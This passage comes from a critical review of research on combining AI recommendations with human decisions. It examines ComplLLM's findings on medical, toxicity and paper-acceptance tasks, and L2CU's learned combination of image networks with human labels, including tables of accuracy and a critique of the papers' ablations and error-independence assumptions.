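They then used three real datasets. In the medical dataset, the recommendation was an image model's estimate of heart trouble from a chest X-ray, the text was the radiologist's report, and blood tests determined the correct answer. In the second, the recommendation came from one demographic group of raters, and a majority of all raters determined whether a chatbot's reply was toxic. In the third, the recommendation was Gemini 2.0 Flash's prediction of whether a conference would accept a paper, and the text was the human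 reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Recommendation alone | With findings from the best other method | With findings from ComplLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart trouble | 81.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Toxic replies | 84.7 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Paper acceptance | 62.7 | 64.9 | 69.2 |

In the medical task, the findings removed about a ninth of the image model's errors. The gain may be small because the radiologists had examined the same X-rays. These figures come from a statistical model that combined the findings with the recommendation, so they don't show how well doctors would use the findings. A cardiologist and an internist who reviewed six cases between them found most of the listed findings relevant, but the cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had missed one patient's history of heart problems.

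Guo and colleagues measured human decisions on the toxic replies by recruiting 232 people online, who each judged 28 conversations. Everyone saw the recommendation. Accuracy was 49.8% with no further help, 48.2% with a direct prediction from another trained model, and 60.9% with ComplLLM's findings and short explanations. The improvement is large, and the researchers had preregistered the analysis. But if these conversations were typical, people could have scored about 85% by copying the recommendation. The findings helped people who were using the recommendation badly, but the experiment doesn't show that the findings help people who use it well.

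In the paper task, a language model that had the paper and all its reviews predicted the decision correctly 76.6% of the time. Adding ComplLLM's findings, which came from the same reviews, raised this to 78.9%. The findings pointed to the parts of the reviews that mattered but contained no new facts about the paper, so the gain came from better use of information the model already had.

### Learning to combine a model with new people

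*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains a neural network to combine an image and a person's label into one answer. The confusion-matrix formula also returns one answer from these inputs, but it doesn't use a neural network to learn the rule for combining them. The *L2CU* system also has to work for people who supplied no training labels.

The researchers group annotators who make similar mistakes. For each annotator, they list 20 labels per class in a fixed order, then cluster the lists. For each group, they estimate a confusion matrix, draw extra artificial labels from it, and train a separate combining network. A new user labels a small set of images with known answers (200 for the CIFAR photographs), and a classifier then assigns the user to a group.

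The system accepts new users only if the image network is more accurate than they are on those images. In the largest test, with CIFAR-10H, it accepted 2,022 of 2,571 people. The accepted users averaged 94.0% accuracy alone and 99.3% when combined with the network. Every accepted user improved, but that is an easy standard because the network alone was right on 97.1% of images, about two points below the combination. An earlier learned combination method, which did not have to handle new users, scored 98.9%.

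Real people supplied the labels that determined their group, but the researchers used confusion matrices to simulate those people's answers to the test images. In the medical test, which used tissue images, the same three pathologists seem to have supplied both the training labels and the matrices for the test, so the results provide little evidence about new users.

### How two wrong answers can produce a right one

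The combination was sometimes right when both the person and the network were wrong. Suppose a picture shows a horse. The network gives "deer" 0.52, "horse" 0.46 and "dog" 0.02, and the person says "dog". People in this group say "dog" for 8% of horses, 2% of deer and 90% of dogs. Multiplying the network's probability for each animal by the matching percentage gives 0.037 for "horse", 0.018 for "dog" and 0.010 for "deer", so the combined answer is "horse".

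Pitawela and colleagues offer a different argument. They assume that the two judges' errors are independent, both overall and among the cases the combination gets right, and conclude that the combination must sometimes be right when both judges are wrong. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If each judge is sometimes wrong when the combination is right, and these errors are independent, then both must sometimes be wrong in those cases. A router is never right when both judges are wrong, so if each judge is sometimes wrong when the router is right, their errors can't be independent among those cases.

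The paper's figures also contradict the assumption. On CIFAR-10H, its formula implies that the combination should correct about 76% of the images that both judges get wrong. Both judges were wrong on 0.22% of all images, and the combination corrected about 23% of those, or 0.05% of all images.

### What the ablation removed

Pitawela and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 training photographs. To see how much each part of the system contributes, they removed the part that encodes the person's label and the part that makes the joint decision.

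| Parts included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70.5% |
| Label encoder only | 77.4% |
| Decision network only | 86.1% |
| Both | 98.9% |

The people alone were right on 83.6% of these images, so the version with neither part was worse than using no model at all. It corrected less than 1% of people's mistakes and changed about 16% of their right answers to wrong ones. The ablation therefore shows that the system needs a trained way to combine its inputs, but the 28 points don't measure the benefit of combining the judges. Measuring that would have required comparing the system with the network alone and with a simple rule such as the confusion-matrix formula.

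The evidence for grouping people is also weaker than it looks. On CIFAR-10H, the paper reports 91.1% accuracy without groups, lower than the 94.0% people achieved on their own. But it also reports that this version changed only 0.6% of their right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy can't have fallen below 93.4%. The reported rates at which it corrected wrong answers and changed right ones imply an accuracy of about 98.7%, which would make grouping worth less than one percentage point. A small benefit would be unsurprising, because the clusters were barely distinct, with a separation score of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means completely separate groups.

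A test with simulated people suggests that the network didn't fully learn their habits. Each person swapped the labels of two classes, such as horse and deer, at a fixed rate. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 86.8% when that rate rose from 60% to 90%. A rule that accounted for the swaps should do better at 90%, because the answer "deer" is then strong evidence for a horse, while at 60% it is only weak evidence. One possible reason for the drop is that L2CU estimates the true labels from a consensus of the annotators, which frequent swaps can corrupt.

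### Changed errors or better combination

None of the three papers reports the error correlation between the person and the model, and none compares it before and after training.

| System | Training target | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and complementary models | Agree with confident people, correct unsure ones | Two specialists and a switch |
| ComplLLM | Find evidence that a recommendation misses | Added information and better use of it |
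| L2CU | Combine an image with a person's label | Learned combination |

Only the first system is designed to change which errors the model's advice contains. The team gained 0.8 points with the complementary model over the standard one, which is the cleanest measure of that change. Training a single model for the team gained 1.8 points over the standard model. Both results fit the 2020 experiments with joint training, in which a model could become worse alone and better in a team. The remaining 4.2 points came from using two models and switching between them. The aligned model shows another problem with penalising correlated errors in training. The penalty would discourage agreement with people's confident mistakes, but under the trust formula this agreement makes people more willing to accept help elsewhere.

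ComplLLM does not change the original recommendation or its errors. Its findings can improve a decision even if the person and the recommending model usually fail on the same cases, as long as the text contains information that distinguishes those cases from the others.

In L2CU's published results on CIFAR-10H, the person was wrong on 6.0% of images, the network on 2.9% and both on 0.22%, which gives a phi of about 0.01. Phi is near zero because the researchers simulated each person's test label from the true class alone, so a blurred photograph was no harder for the person than a clear one. The joint results for the other three image collections don't match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper, so they can't give a reliable estimate of phi. Real people's errors would probably overlap more with the network's, which would leave the combination fewer mistakes to correct.
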